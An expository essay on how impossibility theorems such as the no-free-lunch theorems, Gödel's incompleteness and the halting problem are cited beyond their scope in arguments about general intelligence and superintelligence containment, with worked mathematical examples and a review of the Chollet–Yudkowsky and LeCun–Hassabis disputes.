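# Impossibility theorems cited beyond their scope in debates about advanced AI

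## From a theorem to a claim about AI

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing of a stated kind can meet a stated standard in every case of a stated class. Since the 1960s, philosophers and AI researchers have used a few of the many such proofs in mathematics and computer science to argue about what intelligent machines can and cannot be. The no-free-lunch theorems concern how learning and search methods perform on average over all possible problems, and some researchers conclude from them that general intelligence cannot exist. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern what systems of mathematical axioms can prove, and some philosophers conclude from them that the human mind is not a machine. The halting problem concerns what one computer program can work out about others, and some computer scientists conclude from it that people could neither contain a superintelligence (an AI far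 more capable than the best human minds) nor verify that it is safe.

Serious people have made all three arguments. Lucas (1961) opened *Minds, Machines and Goedel* by writing that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds cannot be explained as machines. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, wrote in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist and that "we know this for a fact", citing the no-free-lunch theorem. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage and disputes it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the same argument against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses it against the idea of a learner that is general regardless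 of the mix of tasks it meets. The best-known version of the halting argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Other theorems have been used in similar ways, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many, including results on voting and fairness.

These arguments would have major consequences if they worked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas's argument would, if successful, refute "strong" AI, the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human. Much of the wide press coverage of the containment proof presented it as showing that any complex AI system would have unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential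 Risk (CSER), points out that if this were true, funders ought to take money away from AI safety research and from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification.

### The premise that mathematics does not supply

Every impossibility theorem is a conditional statement of the form "if a method uses only these tools on this class of cases, then it will not always reach this standard." The proof establishes the conditional, but it does not show that a particular robot, language model or human brain satisfies the "if" part. That requires a separate argument. A bridging premise is the non-mathematical claim that a real system or task satisfies a theorem's conditions.

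Einstein's *Geometry and Experience* (1921) explains why mathematics needs a bridging premise before it can describe the world. Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that mathematical propositions are uncertain where they refer to reality, and "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". The words "point" and "straight line" in an axiomatic geometry are empty placeholders. Theorems about them have no consequences for a measuring rod until someone adds the premise that solid bodies fit together in space as bodies do in Euclid's geometry. Geometry then becomes a branch of physics, and experience can prove it wrong. Einstein's example was a rotating frame of reference, in which measuring rods contract, as relativity theory predicts, and their arrangement stops obeying Euclid's rules. The premise about solid bodies then fails, although Euclid's theorems still follow from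 his axioms.

Einstein also considered the objection that theorems about rigid bodies apply to nothing, since nature contains no perfectly rigid bodies. He thought this much less damaging than it looks, because a physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod accurately enough for it to stand in for an ideal one. A bridging premise can be strictly false and still accurate enough for its purpose. A similar objection in debates about AI is that real computers have finite memories. Pointing this out does not refute an argument from the theory of computation unless the critic also shows that the difference matters to the conclusion.

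Physicists have also had trouble with impossibility proofs, which they call no-go theorems. Several earlier proofs supposedly showed that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", quantities missing from the standard theory. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell began the paper containing his own famous theorem by explaining why those proofs fell far short of showing this. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) concludes that such a theorem sets limits within the theoretical framework of its proof, so a reader has to examine the framework as well as the listed assumptions.

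Economists used Arrow's theorem more constructively. The theorem shows that no procedure can merge individual rankings into one social ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) describes how economists treated these conditions as open to revision, even background ones that had seemed too obvious to mention, such as the requirement that the procedure always produce a ranking. Revising them led to new ways of pursuing the original goal, without anyone having to find a mistake in Arrow's proof.

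The premise that connects a theorem to a claim about AI is often hard to find in the AI literature, but Alfonseca and colleagues state theirs as a numbered assumption. They prove a theorem about arbitrary programs, then assume that a superintelligence's program must be able to simulate any other program, and only then draw a conclusion about containment. CSER disputes the assumption, not the theorem, replying that engineers could in principle build the AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. This disagreement is about engineering, so another proof about arbitrary programs would not settle it.

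### Algorithms, Turing machines and formal systems

The theorems concern mathematical objects, including algorithms. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produces the desired result in a finite number of steps. Long division is a familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls such methods "effective" or "mechanical".

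A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It has finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square and, following a fixed table of rules, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and changes state. The tape is infinite and the machine can run for any number of steps, so the model has unlimited memory and time.

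A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check any proof in the system.

The Church-Turing thesis is a bridging premise that links the first two definitions. It holds that for every algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. It is not a theorem in the usual sense, since "algorithm" is an informal notion, but most computer scientists accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. Some bridging premises have excellent support, so each needs to be judged on its own evidence.

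### Trisecting an angle

A problem from Greek geometry shows how much can lie outside a theorem's conditions. The Greeks could bisect any angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and they wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts with the same tools. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only these tools can do this exactly for every angle in a finite number of steps.

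The proof turns on what the tools can do. In algebraic terms, a straightedge and compass can add, subtract, multiply and divide lengths and take square roots, and that is all. It follows that any length they produce from a unit length is a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients that does not factor further and whose degree is a power of two. Take an angle of 60 degrees. Trisecting it means constructing an angle of 20 degrees, which comes to the same thing as constructing the length x = cos 20°. The triple-angle formula, cos θ = 4cos³(θ/3) − 3cos(θ/3), then gives

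8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This polynomial does not factor over the rational numbers, and its degree, three, is not a power of two, so a 20-degree angle cannot be constructed with compass and straightedge.

Anyone can still trisect a right angle by drawing an equilateral triangle on one of its sides and bisecting the triangle's 60-degree corner, which gives 30 degrees.

Two marks on the straightedge are enough to trisect any angle, by a construction that goes back to Archimedes. Place the angle with its corner at B and one side along a horizontal line. Draw a circle around B whose radius equals the distance between the marks, and call the point where it crosses the other side of the angle A. Extend the horizontal line backwards past B. Slide the ruler, keeping its edge on A, until one mark lies on the circle, at C, and the other lies on the extended line outside the circle, at D. The angle at D,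 which we can call b, is exactly a third of the original. The lengths CD, BC and AB are equal, so the angle at B in triangle BCD is also b. The angle ACB is then 2b, and so is the angle at A, because triangle ABC is isosceles. The original angle is an exterior angle of triangle ABD, so it equals the sum of the angles at A and D, which is 3b.

Someone using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can still trisect an angle as closely as they like. Repeated bisection gives a quarter of the angle, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, and the sum of these parts approaches one third of the angle. For a 60-degree angle, five terms leave an error of about 0.02 degrees, and ten terms leave about 0.00002 degrees.

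None of this weakens Wantzel's theorem. He proved the impossibility of what The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* calls a "specific task using specific methods", so anyone who announces an exact general way to trisect angles using those methods has made a mistake. Steven Dutch, writing for amateurs who still hope to find one, remarks that an exact solution would have no practical use because any desired accuracy is already available. He calls the right angle a trivial special case because the method for trisecting it does not carry over to other angles. That is a fair objection for a geometer seeking a general method, but a carpenter who only needs to trisect a right angle can use the special one. People who build an AI system are often in the carpenter's position, since they are working on one particular system.

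### Five checks on scope

The scope of a theorem is the range of cases, tools, resources and standards of success that its statement covers. Wantzel's theorem rules out a general method for trisecting angles with a compass and unmarked straightedge, but it doesn't cover constructions with a marked ruler. Whether a theorem supports an argument about AI likewise depends on whether it covers the cases at issue. A result about all possible problems or programs may have little bearing on the problems people want solved or the programs they would write.

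A subtler mistake is to read "no method works for all cases" as "there is some case for which no method works." The first means that each method fails somewhere, perhaps in a different place each time. The second is a much stronger claim. No single shoe size fits every adult, but that does not mean some adult has feet that no shoe fits. The stronger claim is true for trisecting angles, because no straightedge-and-compass method can trisect a 60-degree angle, but it took Wantzel's algebra to prove that. It cannot be true in the same way for yes-or-no questions, because for any single question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, although finding out which may be extremely hard. CSER illustrates the mistake with Pythagoras's theorem, which has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

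Another check is whether the theorem and the claim about AI use the same standard of success. Wantzel's theorem concerns exact trisection, while a carpenter needs only a close approximation. In the abstract of the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues call "total containment" impossible in principle. The word "total" matters, because a method that contained nearly every dangerous program would still not meet that standard. This check does not always count against the theorem. A carpenter can ignore a tiny error in an angle, but a person who fears a single catastrophic failure may have good reason to want a guarantee without exceptions.

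Assuming unlimited time and memory can make an impossibility result stronger when the assumption applies to the solver, and weaker when it applies to the machines being examined. If a solver with an infinite tape and endless time must fail, every computer anyone could build must fail too, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proofs of this kind as very strong. But if the machines being examined may also have infinite tapes, the theorem's hard cases need not include any machine of fixed, finite size. By contrast, a proof that a Turing machine can compute a function doesn't show that a real computer could, because some of these functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

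The last check, which has no counterpart in geometry, is whether the argument would apply equally to humans. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, one that can imitate every other Turing machine. A person could therefore run any program in principle, yet, as CSER observes, hardly anyone would call people "unpredictable in principle". An argument that proves too much in this way usually has a faulty bridging premise. Its defenders can also accept the consequence, as Goldfeder and colleagues openly do when they hold that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way either. Their position is consistent, but a limit that humans share gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of humans. Lucas's argument, by contrast, succeeds only if Gödel's theorem limits every machine and does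 not limit the human mind in the same way, so most of the dispute over his argument is about this check.

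## What the no-free-lunch theorems state

A no-free-lunch theorem states that all learning or search algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. The earliest, from the 1990s, concern machine learning, and a 1997 paper extended them to search. Textbooks also use the name for a theorem about each learner's worst task, which does not average over tasks and supports a different conclusion.

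### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, introduce the averaging with a small example. Every morning someone predicts whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A predictor is a rule that fixes a guess for each possible record of earlier bowls: the empty record before the first bowl, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN. With two possible guesses for each of these seven records, there are 2⁷ = 128 predictors.

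The table shows how many wrong guesses three of these predictors make. All three guess T on the first day. After that, one keeps guessing T, one guesses the previous day's result, and one guesses the opposite of that result.

| History | Always T | Repeat yesterday | Reverse yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
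| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The predictors do well on different histories, but every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true of the other 125 predictors.

To see why, fix a predictor and choose any pattern of right and wrong guesses, such as right, wrong, right. Exactly one history produces that pattern. The predictor's first guess is fixed, so if it is right, we know the first bowl. The first bowl determines the second guess, and if that guess is wrong, we know the second bowl. The third bowl follows in the same way. Each of the eight histories therefore matches exactly one of the eight patterns. One pattern has no mistakes, three have one mistake, three have two and one has three. Changing the predictor only changes which history goes with which pattern.

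If all eight histories are equally likely, every predictor gets half its guesses wrong on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### The theorem for supervised learning

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives some inputs with their correct labels and must then label others. The target function is the rule that gives the correct label for every possible input. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is either hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions.

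Suppose the training data cover six of the eight kinds. Off-training-set error is the share of inputs outside its training data that an algorithm gets wrong, here the two remaining kinds. Four target functions fit the six known labels, and they label the other two bowls TT, TN, NT and NN. Whatever the algorithm guesses, it gets both bowls right under one function, one right under two and neither right under the last, so its average error across the four is 1/2.

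A uniform average gives every target function the same weight. Let F be the set of all target functions that assign one of two labels to each of a finite number of inputs, and let err(A, f) be the off-training-set error of algorithm A when f is the target function. For every algorithm A, and every choice of training inputs that leaves out at least one input,

(1/|F|) Σ err(A, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over every f in F and |F| is the number of functions in F.

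Schaffer (1994) wrote in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that positive performance in some learning situations is balanced by an equal amount of negative performance in others. Wolpert (1996) stated in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, for any two algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first has the lower expected off-training-set error as there are on which the second does. His example was cross-validation, a standard method that tests several candidate algorithms on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst, and by this count it outperforms cross-validation as often as it underperforms it.

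Wolpert's version also covers noisy data, in which two identical bowls can have different labels. It then averages over the probability that each kind of bowl is tasty, giving every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. The result holds when every mistake counts the same, but it can fail under other measures of error.

The equality also depends on leaving the training inputs out of the score. If the test covered all eight kinds of bowl, an algorithm that memorised the six known labels would average one mistake in eight, while an algorithm that ignored its data would average four. Most of learning theory counts training inputs, but the difference this makes shrinks quickly as problems grow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million training examples. The two ways of measuring expected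 error then differ by less than about one part in a million, because a new input is almost never one the algorithm has already seen.

Uniform averaging has a far larger effect, because giving all target functions equal weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each input. The training labels then carry no information about the labels of other inputs, however many examples there are. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (Rao and colleagues, 1995) accepted Schaffer's law as true but argued that adding up performance in this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert does not claim that the universe is uniformly random, and wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution.

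Changing the weights on the histories can break the tie in the oatmeal table. Suppose the cook makes the same oatmeal every day, so only TTT and NNN can occur, and the two are equally likely. Over these two histories, the predictor that repeats yesterday's result makes one mistake in six guesses, the one that always guesses T makes three, and the one that reverses yesterday's result makes five.

### The theorem for search

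Search, or optimisation, means looking for the best item in a large collection, such as the shortest of all possible delivery routes. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready considered a finite set X of points to search and a finite set Y of possible values. An objective function assigns a value from Y to every point in X. For deliveries, each route is a point and its length is the value. A black-box search algorithm picks a point, evaluates it, and uses the values found so far to pick the next point. It has no access to the function's formula.

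Let d be any sequence of m costs, and let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a finds exactly that sequence in its first m steps on objective function f. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible objective function.

The proof again works by counting. If an algorithm uses no randomness, each probability is either 1 or 0, so each sum counts the functions on which the algorithm finds d. Such a function must have the m costs in d at the m points the algorithm visits, but it can have any costs at the remaining |X| − m points. There are therefore |Y| to the power |X| − m such functions, regardless of the algorithm. The sums are also equal for algorithms that use randomness.

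Every sequence of costs turns up as often for one algorithm as for any other, so the same is true of every score based on those sequences, such as the lowest cost found after 100 steps. Wolpert and Macready concluded that when the goal is to find the highest value of a function, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that heads downhill.

The count relies on the algorithm visiting m different points. Suppose there are three points, each with the value 0 or 1, and the algorithm has two steps to find a 1. An algorithm that checks two different points succeeds on six of the eight possible functions, but one that checks the same point twice succeeds on only four. Wolpert and Macready therefore count only visits to new points. This loses little generality, since a programmer can stop any algorithm from revisiting points by having it store the ones it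 has visited.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint calculate that any non-repeating algorithm needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) steps to find a best point, where |X| is the number of points in the search space and the average is taken over all functions with exactly n best points. With 999 points and a single best one, the average is 500 steps.

Wolpert and Macready exclude running time from the theorem, so two algorithms can perform equally well after the same number of steps even if one takes a second per step and the other an hour. They also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the objective values of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates. And they point out that two algorithms can have equal average performance even if one wins by a wide margin on a few functions and loses narrowly on many.

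### Sets that are closed under permutation

Nobody needs to search every possible function, and a later "sharpened" theorem identifies exactly the smaller sets on which all algorithms still perform equally. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the points always gives another function in the set. When every function in the set is equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally on it, by every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

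A function on three points, A, B and C, can be written as its values in that order, so 001 is 0 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed under permutation because shuffling the values of any function in it produces a function that is also in the set. If each function is equally likely, every search order finds the 1 in two steps on average. Removing 100 leaves {001, 010}, which is not closed. The 1 is now never at A, so an algorithm that checks B and then C needs 1.5 steps on average, while one that checks A, B and C in order needs 2.5.

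Closed sets are easy to count in this case. There are eight functions from three points to two values, and they fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain:

- 000
- 001, 010, 100
- 011, 101, 110
- 111

Shuffling can turn a function into any other member of its group but not into a member of another group, so a closed set must contain all of each group or none of it. The four groups therefore give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight functions form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets in total, so one in 17 is closed.

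Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, proved the general formula by the same reasoning. The number of groups, g, is the number of ways to choose |X| items from |X| + |Y| − 1, and the fraction of non-empty sets that are closed is

(2^g − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1).

For three points and two values, g is 4 and the formula gives 15 closed sets out of 255. For eight points and two values, g is 9 and only 511 of roughly 10⁷⁷ sets are closed, a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁴.

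These numbers are weak evidence about practical problems. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) objects that the problems people want to solve are not drawn at random from all possible sets. Any particular set, closed or not, would be extremely improbable in such a draw.

Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which starts from structure in the search space. Along any ordinary footpath, for example, the heights of neighbouring points never differ by the full range from lowest to highest. Shuffling the heights could put the highest point next to the lowest, so the set of ordinary paths is not closed under shuffling. The same reasoning applies wherever some points are neighbours, others are not, and there is a limit on how sharply values can change between neighbours. It follows only that the algorithms do not all tie on every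 measure, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. The argument does not show which algorithm is best on such a set, or by how much.

The tie can hold even when some functions are more likely than others. In *Recent Results*, Igel and Toussaint show that it holds exactly when functions in the same group are equally likely. In the three-point case, 000 could be far more likely than 111, but 001, 010 and 100 would have to be equally likely.

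### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a theorem of the same name that they describe as "rather different" from those of Wolpert and Macready. It concerns learners that assign one of two labels to each input after seeing m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner there is a task, consisting of a target function and a probability distribution over inputs, on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of drawing training examples that leave it with an error of more than 1/8. A different learner, however, solves the same task perfectly. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a formal, computer-checkable proof of this theorem.

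The statement contains no average over tasks, although the proof uses one:

1. Choose 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and consider every possible way to label them.
2. The learner sees at most m of these inputs, so at least half are new to it.
3. On each new input, the learner's guess is wrong under exactly half of the labellings that fit what it has seen. Its error, averaged over all the labellings, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
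4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, so there is a task on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.
5. An expected error of 1/4 is impossible if the error exceeds 1/8 less than one time in seven.

The proof uses the uniform average only to show that there is a task on which the learner does badly, so the theorem holds whether or not real tasks are uniformly distributed. The lower bound on the learner's error also rises as the number of possible inputs grows. If there are at least 100 times as many possible inputs as training examples, there is a task on which the learner's expected error is at least 0.495, barely better than guessing.

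The order of the words "for every learner there is a task" matters, as in the shoe-size example. The bad task depends on the learner, and the theorem does not produce a single task that defeats all learners. Every bad task can be solved by some learner, though possibly only by a trivial one that ignores its data and always outputs the right target function.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this kind "absolute" because they do not depend on how anyone weights the possible situations. They do not imply that all learners are equally good. They require only that every learner fail somewhere, so one learner could still beat another on nearly every task. Belot studied learners that try to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and proved that for some versions of this problem, every learner has a superior that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no learner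 is best.

### What is missing from the theorems

Three things that matter to arguments about AI appear in none of these theorems:

- The tasks that people want done. The uniform average gives the same weight to a rule that separates spam from ordinary email as to one that labels each message by a coin toss. The worst-case theorem guarantees that a bad task exists, but it might be one that nobody would ever set.
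- Scale. The theorems treat an algorithm as a rule that turns data into guesses, and have no term for its number of parameters or the computing power behind it. More training data do not help under the uniform average, but only because the labels are effectively coin tosses. That is no evidence about what more data would do for a system that translates languages.
- Any limit on a learner facing structured problems. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the label changes only once, at an unknown cut-off. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that 369 examples are then enough for a simple learner to have a 95% chance of getting its error down to 1% or less, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

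## The argument that no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence

François Chollet wrote *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) against a particular forecast. In the forecast, an AI with slightly more general problem-solving ability than people designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, and machines soon leave human intelligence far behind. Chollet objected that nothing has general problem-solving ability in the first place. In numbered form, his argument from the no-free-lunch theorem is:

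1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to outperform random chance across all possible problems.
3. Therefore, there is no such thing as general intelligence.

The passage that MIRI quotes in its reply contains the first and last of these lines but not the middle one. The first line is a rough version of the theorem, and it is true if "across all possible problems" means a uniform average over them. The middle line is a premise about what "general" requires, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

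The argument succeeds if general intelligence means beating chance on the uniform average over all possible problems. It also succeeds if the term means beating chance on every problem, since such a system would beat chance on average too. But people who hope for general intelligence, or fear it, usually mean a system that could quickly learn subjects as different as Portuguese and plumbing. Such subjects make up a vanishingly small share of all possible problems. A system can excel at all of them and still average no better than chance, if it does badly on enough problems where past experience misleads.

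Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, criticised the argument in a reaction that MIRI quotes. He described the theorem as the trivial statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and wrote that using it to say anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

Chollet also drew a milder lesson, that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". He pointed out that every intelligent system we know is specialised: a Go program for playing Go, an octopus for being an octopus, and a human for being human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the MIRI reply, agrees that humans are not absolutely general but denies that they are therefore no more general than octopuses. He argues that humans were able to walk on the Moon, although evolution had not prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough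 like the Earth that learning from experience still works there.

### A ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky compares methods of predicting a series of coin flips to show how one can be more general than another without beating chance everywhere. The "coin" can be any source of heads and tails, fair or not.

The narrowest method always gives heads a probability of 0.73, so it learns nothing from earlier flips. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias.

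Laplace's rule of succession does learn. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The formula follows from the assumption that, before any flips, every possible bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With no flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 0.665. If the true probability is 0.73, the rule's estimate will be close to it after a couple of hundred flips, and the same is true if it is 0.07.

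Laplace's rule uses only the total numbers of heads and tails, so it can't detect patterns in their order. If the sequence HTTHTTHTT continues, the rule's probability of heads approaches 1/3 for every flip. A person soon notices the repetition and predicts each flip with near certainty.

Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above a person. This method considers every program that could have produced a sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, but given enough data, it would learn any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate.

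The table shows how often each method would be right in the long run if it had to name the more likely side before every flip. The "coin-tosser" guesses at random.

| Source of the flips | Coin-tosser | Fixed 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Person who spots patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with probability 0.73 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heads with probability 0.07 | 50% | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| HTT, repeated | 50% | 33% | 67% | nearly 100% |
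| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row is the uniform average of the no-free-lunch theorem, so every method ties there. The ladder appears only in the other rows.

A more general method does give something up, but Yudkowsky argues that the loss is small, and a calculation supports this. One way to score forecasters of coin flips is to multiply the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. If 500 of 1,000 flips are heads, a forecaster who always says 50-50 scores about 25 times as high as one who uses Laplace's rule. If 730 are heads, the forecaster using Laplace's rule scores more than 10⁴⁶ times as high as the other.

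Yudkowsky's reply also relies on an explicit bridging premise, that simple patterns tend to continue in our universe. If a thousand perfect alternations of heads and tails were followed by either side equally often, the ability to spot alternation would be useless. No theorem rules out such a universe, so his case depends on evidence that real data have structure.

Chollet also suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands and a movable head. Yudkowsky answers that a built-in expectation need not be a permanent limit. Suppose Laplace's rule starts as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. Its first forecast is then 73/100, the same as the fixed method's. If the coin actually lands heads only 7% of the time, the forecast falls to 0.13 after 1,000 flips and to about 0.08 after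 10,000, while the fixed method always stays at 0.73. Biologists would have to determine which of the two the brain's motor system resembles. In any case, Yudkowsky adds, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, since they learn to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet later used "general" in a more modest sense. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his 2019 definition of intelligence, which rates a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In it, he described human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". This view is close to Yudkowsky's, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict it.

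### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

The dispute resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the phrase for human-level intelligence, when human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general from the inside. As an example, he said humans are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

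Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that the no-free-lunch point applies to real systems, which must specialise to some degree in the kind of data they learn from. But he argued that a general system's design allows it, in theory, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

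After that concession, the two men no longer disagreed about the theorem. Hassabis's own claim, however, is too strong as it stands. A universal Turing machine can run any program it is given, but learning means finding the right program from examples. No single program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. For any program that always makes a prediction, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every item wrong. Hassabis is right that for each computable task there is a program that a universal machine could run to perform it, but this doesn't explain how the machine would find that program.

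LeCun answered at greater length in February 2026, in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They deny confusing the two notions. They take universal intelligence to be the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal machine, but think it would make no difference if it were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

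Simple counting supports them on this last point. If 100 yes-or-no features completely describe each question, and each answer is yes or no, there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible rules for answering the questions, where 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so it can represent at most 2^b different rules. A system with 10¹⁵ bits, which is more than 100 terabytes, can therefore represent at most 2^(10¹⁵) of the roughly 2^(10³⁰) rules. This argument assumes only that memory is finite and uses no theorem about learning. It doesn't settle whether that tiny fraction includes rules for the problems people care about, as Hassabis was claiming when he called the brain "extremely general".

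The same reasoning implies that humans lack general intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a programmer can now easily create software that plays far better, and that some animals navigate by echolocation, which humans do poorly. But accepting this makes the argument much less interesting, because if humans are not general, a system can do science, run a country and design computers without being general. Chollet was originally arguing against the forecast of self-improving AI, which requires a machine that is better than people at designing AI, not one that beats chance on all possible problems.

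Goldfeder and colleagues would not dispute this, since they say that AI can be groundbreaking without being general. In place of artificial general intelligence they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, or something more. Their reply is a reasonable complaint about terminology. They say that wording matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim merely at imitating humans.

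### Finite energy and the case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They argue that nobody could build such a system because no single algorithm works best for every problem. That would follow if the definitions required a system to be the best at every problem, but one definition they reject as infeasible, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, does not. It measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Because this weighting differs from the uniform average on which the theorem depends, agents can earn very different scores.

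They then put the point "differently", in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a limited set of tasks should do better. This is a new argument, since the no-free-lunch theorems don't involve energy. It assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But someone who has learned long division can divide any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without having set aside effort for each pair. The assumption is reasonable for tasks with nothing in common, such as memorising unrelated telephone numbers, but many tasks people want done overlap heavily.

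They conclude that specialists outperform generalists, so the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, and they say the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect this. The theorem implies that an algorithm can beat its rivals on a problem only by suiting that problem better, but it doesn't imply that an algorithm becomes better suited to a problem by suiting fewer others. Averaged uniformly over all problems, specialists and generalists perform equally well, as all algorithms do.

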